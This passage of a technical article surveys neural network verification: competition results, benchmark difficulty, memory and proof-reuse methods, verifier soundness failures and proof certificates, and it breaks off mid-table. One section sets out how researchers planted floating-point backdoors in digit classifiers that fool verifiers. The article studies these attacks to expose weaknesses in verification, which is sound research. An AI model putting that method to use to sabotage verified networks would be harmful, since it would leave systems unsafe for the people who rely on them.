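The undecidability result is also narrow. It concerns networks designed to imitate a computer, using exact numbers with unlimited digits. A real controller stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many states, and checking them all would in principle give an answer. This would usually take far too long, but the theorem doesn't show that verifying a trained controller requires it, so the practical limits have to be measured.

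### The competition in 2026 and 2025

The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries and 6 extended ones with 245. A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost:

- 8 virtual processor cores and a V100 graphics processor with 16 GB of memory
- 32 virtual cores and an A10G graphics processor with 24 GB
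- 64 virtual cores and no graphics processor

Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, normally within a total of six hours. The limits ranged from 20 seconds per query for safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, to an hour for one from Collins Aerospace, and averaged 141 seconds in the regular track. On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional share. The maximum score was therefore 2,400 in 2026, compared with 1,600 in 2025, when the regular track had 16 benchmarks and ran on the same machines.

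These are the regular-track results that Ladner and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues report for nine of the tools:

| Tool | Score 2026 | UNSAT 2026 | SAT 2026 | Score 2025 | UNSAT 2025 | SAT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | – | – | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
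| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, so its UNSAT answers are informed guesses, not proofs. Some other tools also gave wrong answers and lost points for them. Four more newcomers, ACT, Agate, Bright and n2v, each settled between 254 and 2,048 queries in 2026.

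α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 queries, or 94% of the regular track. It also had the best result on all six extended benchmarks. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with only 56 fewer queries settled. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, star sets and tuned slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

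SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, gives an idea of how much more complex methods contribute. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Much of the difference in proofs probably comes from splitting queries into cases, which SuperSimple never does, but SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and had no results on some benchmarks.

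In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 regular queries, or 95%. This figure overstates the state of the art, because 1,080 of the queries came from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Without them the share is 92%. On the nine extended benchmarks, which fewer teams had voted for, α,β-CROWN settled 606 of 749 queries, or 81%. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the tools under a second rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. α,β-CROWN won under both rules and scored the full 1,600 points under the second.

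One benchmark, the two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 100 seconds per query, allows a rough comparison between the years. Out of 200 queries, the number settled rose from 129 to 160 for α,β-CROWN and from 112 to 137 for NeuralSAT. The images may have differed, so part of the gain could be luck.

### VGG-16 and the trouble with counting parameters

VGG-16 classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network has 150,528 inputs. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, randomly chose the images and the values to change. The queries range from changing one value to changing all 150,528.

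In 2025 α,β-CROWN resolved every query in this range, proving all but one, which had a counterexample. nnenum, which ran only on CPUs, proved 14 queries, and PyRAT proved 13. NNV found the counterexample but did not prove any queries.

These proofs do not show that verifiers can establish useful properties of a network this large in general, because most of the network is irrelevant when only one input value changes. Each of the roughly 3.2 million neurons in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so one colour value can affect at most 576 of them. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, few neurons can switch phase and need a split.

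Other benchmarks from 2025 confirm that parameters and difficulty do not go together. The last column gives the queries that α,β-CROWN settled:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
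| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 171 of 220 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

The shares partly reflect how each team chose its queries. The vision transformer team, for example, removed every image that an attack could break or that a simple method could verify. Parameter counts can also overstate a network's size. The lattice networks naturally have many separate paths, but most tools accept only fully connected layers, so the benchmark's creator stacked the paths into large matrices made up mostly of zeros, which count as parameters.

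### What makes a query hard

The most direct measure of difficulty is the number of undecided neurons. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. For example, if an active neuron's input z always lies between 0 and 2, its output equals 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), so two undecided neurons can replace it. The rewrite makes a property harder to verify without changing whether it holds. On a benchmark of both original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries, and no other tool settled more than 35%.

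**Input dimension.** Splitting the input region works best when a network has few inputs. The lattice networks have two, and α,β-CROWN settled every query over the whole square in which both inputs range from −2 to 2. Just over half of the answers were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than proofs. But having many inputs does not by itself make a query hard, as the VGG-16 results show.

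For a given network, a larger input region leaves more neurons undecided, which is why Reluplex slowed so sharply on ACAS Xu. Beyond some size, however, counterexamples become easy to find, as they did on the Boeing obstacle classifier. The hardest regions tend to be those just small enough for the property to be true.

Depth makes verification harder because each layer adds neurons and loosens the bounds passed to the next layer. If a verifier uses only intervals, their width grows roughly as ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ depends on the absolute values of the weights. The toy network's first layer has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, which give ρ = 2, so each further layer of that kind would double the width. CROWN avoids much of this growth, but its running time rises with the square of the number of layers.

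**Training.** A 2026 benchmark makes it possible to compare networks that engineers trained specifically to be verifiable. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness:

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
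|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for the larger ε caused fewer timeouts, although each query covered a much larger region. This is probably because training for a larger ε gives tighter bounds, though it also greatly reduces accuracy. Region size and training therefore have to be considered together.

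The wider network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but width made no difference to timeouts at 8/255. In the first two rows, timeouts also make it unclear which network is better. The wider one has the lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out were robust, its true figure would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard one. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and running those one after another would take 35 days.

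The competition used 60 queries from this set, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck settled 33, and NeuralSAT, in third place, settled 20.

### Memory and several processors

A verifier that works on a graphics processor can also run out of memory. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. CROWN also stores matrices of coefficients, which describe how the output depends on each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods for training large models to spread this memory load across two processors with 48 GB each.

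Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients between two processors, so each does half of the calculation. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory per processor fell from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. The bounds stayed correct, and with one pair of divided layers they were practically identical to those from a single processor. In deeper networks, calculating the intermediate bounds with CROWN would require constant communication, so the method uses interval arithmetic instead. With six layers, this made the bounds useless for most purposes.

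Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before it needs it, and deletes it afterwards. Both processors therefore do the same arithmetic as a single one would, and the limits match bit for bit. Suppose a network has d layers of h neurons, and the verifier holds C coefficient matrices at once. The approximate peak memory on each of P processors, counted in stored numbers, is:

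- one processor: (d + C)·h²
- tensor parallelism: (d + C)·h²/P
- fully sharded: (d/P + 1 + C)·h²

The extra 1 represents the full matrix in use at that moment. With four layers and two processors, the formula predicts a saving of 12 to 20% for the fully sharded method if C is between 1 and 4. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured 34 to 39% on wide networks, and attributed the difference to overheads the formula leaves out. Memory use before the start of the calculation fell by 80 to 90%. They also completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 classifiers this way.

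In an early version of the experiment, the fully sharded method appeared to have a 27-fold advantage because the single processor was working on larger batches of cases. The comparison became fair only once both versions processed the same number of cases per round.

The savings matter less once branch and bound begins. A batch of 2,000 cases needs 2,000 sets of slopes but only one copy of the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes fill most of the memory at this stage, and neither method was designed to divide the slopes. Adding processors in this way can therefore make room for wider networks, but the memory used by the slopes remains the main obstacle to large searches.

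### The limits of reusing proofs

A verifier can also save time by reusing part of one proof in the next. This is useful when a single image requires many queries, for example when an attacker may change any few pixels completely and the verifier must check each choice of pixels. After proving one query, the verifier can store a template, a box of values at some inner layer for which the rest of the network is known to give a correct answer. If a later query's values at that layer all lie inside the box, the verifier can stop there.

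Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, worked out when this pays. For a network with L layers and a template at layer k, the speedup is:

- S = 1 / (1 + c − ρₖ(L − k)/L)

Here ρₖ is the share of queries that fit a template, and c is the time needed to create and check the templates, relative to the time ordinary verification takes. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template is at layer 2 and c is 0.05. If 60% of the queries fit, S is about 1.6. If only 5% fit, S is about 0.99, so the templates make verification slightly slower.

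The toy network shows why few queries may fit a template. Take two queries that both have x1 between 0.5 and 1. In the first, x2 is between −1 and −0.6, so neuron 1 outputs at most 0.4 and neuron 2 at most 2. In the second, x2 is between 0.6 and 1, and the two bounds are swapped. Intervals alone prove y ≤ 2.4 for each query, which is within the limit of 2.5. But a template box that covers both queries must allow each neuron to output up to 2, which gives only y ≤ 4 and so can't prove that the limit holds.

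In general, a neuron that is undecided in any of the queries is also undecided in a template that covers them all. If different queries leave different neurons undecided, a broad template becomes too imprecise to prove, while a narrow one fits very few queries. Das and colleagues therefore measured how many neurons keep a fixed phase across a group of queries. They studied twelve networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, which differed in training method and in whether they classified digits or small photographs. The share of queries that fit a template varied widely, and templates were unlikely to save time where few neurons kept a fixed phase across the group.

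The tool FastCert tries a small sample of queries first, then either chooses the layers for the templates or uses no templates. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method, saving seven hours over the whole set of tasks. These results are for fast incomplete verifiers. Elsaleh and colleagues added clause reuse to Marabou, a complete verifier, and got somewhat larger gains. Both methods speed up a series of related queries, but the verifier still has to prove the first query without help.

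## How a verifier can give a wrong answer

Even when a verifier reports UNSAT, the deployed network is only as safe as the answer suggests if three conditions hold:

- The verifier's program has no bug that affects the answer.
- Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic has not made its limits wrong.
- The network that runs computes the same outputs as the network that the verifier analysed.

Researchers have found failures of all three.

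### Bugs in the verifier

The organisers of the yearly competition seldom know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports SAT must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every UNSAT answer counts as a proof, so a benchmark with few counterexamples is a weak test of soundness. In 2023 Marabou reported UNSAT on every query in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute those answers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that they turned out to be unsound because of a problem with how Marabou used an external solver.

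The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported UNSAT on all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported it on 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, but there was no way to confirm the answers that ACT alone gave.

The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem because its creator, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, knew the answers from the start. Fifty of the logic formulas behind its networks have a solution and 50 have none. A tool that reports UNSAT for a solvable formula, or SAT for an unsolvable one, is certainly wrong. SobolBox gave 33 incorrect results on this benchmark in 2025, and SuperSimple gave 14 in 2026. However, every SAT ReLU network has a single hidden layer, so the benchmark tests only part of a verifier's code.

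SoundnessBench uses trained networks with planted counterexamples. Most verifiers run an adversarial attack before they attempt a proof, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the proof code had started. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to hide the counterexamples from attacks:

1. For half of the examples in a synthetic dataset, they chose a random point in the permitted box around the example and a random wrong label for it.
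2. They trained the network to give the planted point its wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, they repeatedly attacked the network and trained it to classify the inputs that the attack found correctly. This conflicts with the previous aim, so they trained on the results of several recent attacks at once.
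4. They ran a stronger attack on the finished network and discarded every planted counterexample that it found.

The other half of the examples have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every answer is SAT. The full benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

### Incorrect results in the competition

The 2025 competition included 50 SoundnessBench queries, all of them SAT. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT reported UNSAT on 12 and CORA on 18. The rule for accepting counterexamples determined whether those 30 answers counted as errors.

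Kaulen and colleagues counted errors under both of their rules: the strict one, under which a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' own machine, and the tolerant one, which forgave a miss of up to a millionth. These are the numbers of incorrect results in the regular track:

| Tool | Strict rule | Tolerant rule | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
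| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

All 433 additional errors are UNSAT answers. A counterexample that narrowly failed on the organisers' machine could refute another tool's UNSAT answer under the tolerant rule but not under the strict one. Each tool received credit for the same number of counterexamples under both rules, so under the strict rule two contradictory answers sometimes both earned points. On SoundnessBench, for example, α,β-CROWN earned points for refuting all 50 properties and CORA for proving 18 of them.

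The choice of rule could change which tool won a benchmark. NNV reported UNSAT on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, far more than any other tool, and came first under the strict rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these answers.

Neither column is an exact count of false proofs, because both also include SAT answers without a valid counterexample, and because a tolerance can make a true property look false. In the toy network, y never exceeds 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. Under a rule that allows x1 to be as high as 1.0000005, a "counterexample" with y = 2.000001 would count as valid.

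For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region, and they recomputed the output with fixed software versions. If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's UNSAT answer. This means that two contradictory answers can both earn points.

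In that year's regular track, Agate gave 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Most of these are probably faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer reported a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on safeNLP, where it had made none in 2025. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so the stricter check on inputs may explain the new errors.

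Some tools help developers find bugs in their own verifiers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the limits that ACT computed. DelBugV takes a network on which a verifier has already failed and shrinks it until only the part that causes the error remains. Neither tool can show that a verifier has no bugs left.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier without programming errors can still be wrong if it ignores rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number has room for 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can therefore represent only every second whole number, and 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition:

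| Calculation in 32-bit arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 |

Let s be this sum, whose exact value is 1. Adding s to the toy network's output means y can reach 3, which breaks the limit of 2.5. But a verifier that adds from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic computes s as 0, so it finds that y is at most 2 and reports UNSAT.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) ran such a test in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They inserted a neuron that computes such a sum into a classifier of handwritten digits, so that the exact value of the sum makes the classifier mislabel almost every digit. β-CROWN, which ignores rounding errors when it computes its limits, ran in 32-bit arithmetic and nevertheless reported that 97 of the first 100 test images were robust.

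Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues had already fooled a complete verifier in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They added a backdoor to a network, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers under a condition the attacker has chosen, such as a bright pixel in the top left corner. The backdoor's weights caused numerical errors in the mixed-integer optimiser the verifier relied on, so the verifier missed the changed behaviour. When Szász and colleagues tried this attack on several verifiers, it fooled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation. It did not fool DeepPoly or DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, or 64-bit β-CROWN.

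Verifiers differ in how fully they account for rounding error. DeepPoly and DeepZ add an allowance for the rounding error of each operation. MN-BaB adds a small constant in certain places. MIPVerify rounds its initial rough bounds outwards but passes the problem to Gurobi, which does not round outwards.

### A network that runs differently from the one analysed

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic normally proves a statement about the real-valued network, in which every sum is exact. Suppose the toy network adds 1 − s to its output instead of s. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so y never exceeds 2 and the property is true. On a 32-bit machine that adds from left to right, however, s is 0 and y can reach 3. The proof is correct, but the network that runs is unsafe. (Errors when engineers export a model to another format can cause a similar mismatch.)

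In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard described an attack based on differences between the verifier's floating-point arithmetic and the deployed network's. According to Szász and colleagues, it works only if the two use different precision. Their attacks can also exploit the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, this order can also vary from run to run.

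They started from a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, which earlier researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They added a detector neuron that computes a constant sum. If the sum comes out as it does in the chosen target environment, the network shifts its output scores by one place, whatever the input. Almost every digit then gets the wrong label, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

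Let ω be the number beyond which adding 1 has no effect, which is 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The detectors use these sums:

- **Precision** computes ω + 1 − ω, which is 0 at the precision that ω belongs to and 1 at a higher one.
- **Order1** repeats a block 15 times. Each block adds ω/4 four times, then 1, then −ω/4 four times. The exact total is 15, but adding from left to right gives 0.
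- **Order2** adds 1/256 to itself until it has 512 copies, then adds ω and subtracts it. The exact total is 2, but it becomes 0 if ω comes early in the sum.
- **Order3** does the same with 512 ones. The exact total is 512, and it becomes 0 only if ω comes first or second.

They ran the three order-based networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two processor types (CPU or GPU), and two batch sizes (1 or 10 images). They also gave all four kinds of network to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. Since the network misbehaves on every image in its target environment, the correct result is that no image is robust.

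| Detector | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Verifiers that missed a backdoor usually reported 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust, the same as for the original classifier. Order1 is easy to detect because its exact sum triggers the bad behaviour. With Order2 and Order3, the network is harmless when computed exactly, and the bad behaviour appears only in some deployments. Four configurations detected Order2, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to wide limits or a lucky order of addition, since none of the methods guarantees detection.

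Small changes to the computing environment could trigger a backdoor. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, the Order1 network mislabelled nearly every image when it processed them one at a time but worked normally with batches of 10.

Anyone who inspected these sabotaged networks would notice their enormous weights, although an attacker could spread the weights over several layers. The Order3 backdoor did not activate in any tested environment. The experiments therefore show that a proof gives no protection against a malicious supplier who knows how the network will run, but they do not measure how often rounding changes the answers of an honestly trained network.

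The competition provides some evidence about ordinary networks. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They had not noticed this in earlier years, and they added the tolerant rule because of it. The difference in rounding affects only inputs very close to the edge of a property, but a verifier's worst case is often such an input.

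### Remedies

With **outward rounding**, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For the sum above, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0 to 2, which contains the true value. This protects a proof about the exact network from the verifier's rounding. The limits become wider, so some proofs fail or need more splits. Outward rounding can also be hard to combine with fast hardware. PyRAT runs on graphics processors as well as ordinary processors, but its developers promise floating-point soundness only on the ordinary processors.

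Outward rounding does not guarantee correct bounds for a deployed network that adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. If the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 in single precision, no step needs rounding, and its interval contains only 16,777,218. A machine that computes (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 in the same precision gets 16,777,216, which is outside that interval.

A verifier that does exact arithmetic with fractions has no rounding error, but it runs much more slowly, which is why Reluplex uses floating-point numbers. Certificates can reduce the slowdown by leaving the exact arithmetic to a separate checker, which also guards against bugs in the verifier. In either case, the proof is still about the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so it would not have ruled out the Order2 or Order3 backdoors.

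A verifier can model the deployed arithmetic if the machine always adds in the same known order. The verifier adds in that order, at the same precision, and rounds outwards. Szász and colleagues proved that, for sums, the resulting interval contains the machine's output. Engineers then have to keep the hardware, the library and the batch size fixed, or repeat the proof when one of them changes.

If the order of addition can vary, the verifier must find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, and simple rules, such as starting with the largest number, do not work. Starting with the large number gave the smaller result in the previous example, but it can also give the larger one. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1.25 to 16,777,216 three times gives 16,777,222, while adding the three small numbers together first gives 16,777,220.

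Engineers can also change the network so that its arithmetic is easier to model. If it uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, researchers can bound the rounding error of the deployed network. However, the quantised network may be less accurate than the original, and the proof applies only to the quantised version.

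## Proof certificates and the programs that check them

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, and proving a program of that size correct is close to infeasible. A certificate makes this unnecessary because a much smaller program, the proof checker, can check the verifier's reasoning. If a correct checker accepts the certificate, the query is UNSAT, even if the verifier has bugs.

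### What an UNSAT certificate contains

A SAT answer needs no certificate beyond the counterexample. But no single input can show that the toy network's output y never reaches 2.5, so a certificate for that claim has to cover the whole square of inputs.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point splits on one neuron, with one branch for each phase, and each leaf is a case that Marabou refuted using only linear arithmetic. A leaf contains a list of multipliers called a Farkas vector.

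Suppose a case consists of linear equations, written A·V = 0, where V lists the variables and each variable has a lower and an upper limit. In the form that Isac and colleagues use, the Farkas lemma states that exactly one of these is true:

- some V within the limits satisfies all the equations
- there are multipliers w, one for each equation, such that w·A·V is negative for every V within the limits

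Given w, which holds a multiplier for each equation, the checker multiplies the left side of each equation by its multiplier and adds up the results. It finds the largest value this sum could have by setting each variable to its upper limit if its coefficient in the sum is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. If that value is below 0, the case contains no counterexample, because a counterexample would make the left side of every equation 0, and so the sum would be 0 too.

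For the toy query y ≥ 2.5, let t1 and t2 be the differences between each neuron's output and its input. The equations are:

- E1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- E3: a1 + a2 − y = 0
- E4: z1 + t1 − a1 = 0
- E5: z2 + t2 − a2 = 0

An active neuron has t = 0, and an inactive one has a = 0. These are the multipliers for the three cases:

| Case | Multipliers for E1 to E5 | Sum of the equations | Largest value |
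|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | a1 + a2 − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | x1 + x2 + t1 + a2 − y | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2·x1 + t1 + t2 − y | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The first row uses the limit a2 ≤ 2, which does not follow from the linear equations alone. A certificate can justify it with a lemma, which combines a Farkas vector with a rule about ReLU. Here E2 shows that z2 is at most 2, and the rule is that a neuron whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2. The checker rejects any lemma that does not follow a rule on its fixed list of permitted rules.

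Lemmas can also replace splits. Since a1 and a2 are each at most 2, y can only reach 2.5 if both are at least 0.5. Both neurons must then be active, so the certificate needs only the last row of the table.

Small errors in the multipliers often do no harm. If rounding changed the multiplier of E2 in the last row to 0.999, the largest value would be −0.498, and the checker would still accept the leaf. If the verifier wrote 0 by mistake, the largest value would be 1.5, and the checker would reject the leaf. A rejection means only that this certificate fails to prove the property, which may still be true.

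Marabou needs little extra computation to get the multipliers. The simplex method adds multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou only has to record which multiples it has added. It may tighten the variables' limits thousands of times in one search. It keeps one vector for each variable's current lower limit and one for its upper limit, and updates them as the limits change, so it doesn't have to store a proof of every step.

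### Why some certificates must be long

A Farkas vector has only one number per equation, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that always gave short certificates would imply that NP = coNP, settling a famous open question.

If every UNSAT query had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same, and most complexity theorists believe they are different. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that can be checked quickly, and coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has such evidence. In verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists, so an UNSAT certificate is evidence for a "no". Any logic formula with no solution can be translated into a network, as the SAT ReLU benchmark does, and the certificate for the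 resulting query would be a short proof that the formula has no solution. Every problem in NP can be translated into such formulas, so every "no" in NP would have short evidence too.

The argument applies to certificates in any format, not just trees of Farkas vectors. But it concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out short certificates for the networks that engineers train in practice.

### Marabou's certificates in 2022

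Isac and colleagues first tried their certificates on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as UNSAT. Recording the certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average. They had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so this figure does not include any time lost by running without them.

The checker accepted all but 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves. For 97 of the 113 queries it accepted every leaf, and most of the other 16 had only a few faulty leaves. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each one as UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right and only the recorded multipliers were wrong. General SMT solvers are far too slow to verify a whole ACAS Xu network, but they can re-prove single leaves because Marabou has already done the case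 splitting.

### Removing unused lemmas

Certificates take up a lot of memory, even for small networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to recording the whole proof, whose size depends heavily on the number of splits. Marabou also records every lemma when it derives it, whether or not the proof will need it.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the lemmas that the proof does not need. Their method has two steps:

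1. **Tracing dependencies.** Whenever Marabou refutes a leaf, the method looks at which limits the Farkas vector uses and which lemmas produced them. It then does the same for the vectors inside those lemmas, and so on back to the original query. Marabou can delete any lemma that this search never reaches.
2. **Using the slack.** Suppose the largest value at a leaf is −0.5, and replacing a tightened limit with the original one would raise it to −0.3. The value is still negative, so the leaf does not need the tightened limit or its lemma. One version of the method drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first. Another version starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas.

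Across six benchmarks, the method with the second ordering made certificates 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut the time to check them by 29 to 88%. It usually made solving slower, by up to 20%. The results on ACAS Xu show why size matters. Each of the 180 queries had a limit of five hours and 16 GB of memory, and the averages cover only the queries that every version solved:

| Version | Vectors per certificate | Solving time | Checking time | Properties proved | Out of memory |
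|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s | 82 | 57 |
| Tracing only | 59,231 | 300 s | 9 s | 107 | 0 |
| Tracing and slack, smallest effect first | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s | 104 | 11 |
| Tracing and slack, most dependencies first | 53,145 | 288 s | 8 s | 96 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from tracing, which also proved the most properties when used alone. The slack step made certificates slightly smaller, but some queries ran out of memory again.

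### A checker that is itself proved correct

Marabou's original checker is an ordinary C++ program, so it could have bugs or make rounding errors too. In 2025 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a replacement, with a proof of its correctness, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and an interactive theorem prover, so the proof applies to the same code that checks the certificates. That code uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors.

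The theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree for a query, no assignment of values to the variables satisfies the query. The proof starts at the leaves and works up to the root:

- **Leaves.** If the Farkas vector passes the check, the case has no solution. This requires only the easy direction of the Farkas lemma, that valid multipliers and a solution cannot both exist.
- **Splits.** Any solution to a query also satisfies one of its two branches. For a split on a neuron, this is because either z is at most 0 and a is 0, or z is at least 0 and t is 0.
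- **The whole tree.** If neither branch has a solution, the query they came from has none either. Repeating this step leads back to the original query.

The theorem does not cover lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues implemented the lemma rules in Imandra but have not yet proved them sound, so they turned off lemmas in Marabou for their tests. This limits the checker to easier queries, because lemmas are one of Marabou's main ways of handling larger ones.

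They tested the checker on a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLU neurons and on robot controllers with 32. It accepted all 456 certificates that they gave it, as did the C++ checker. These are the average times:

| Networks | Solving with Marabou | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
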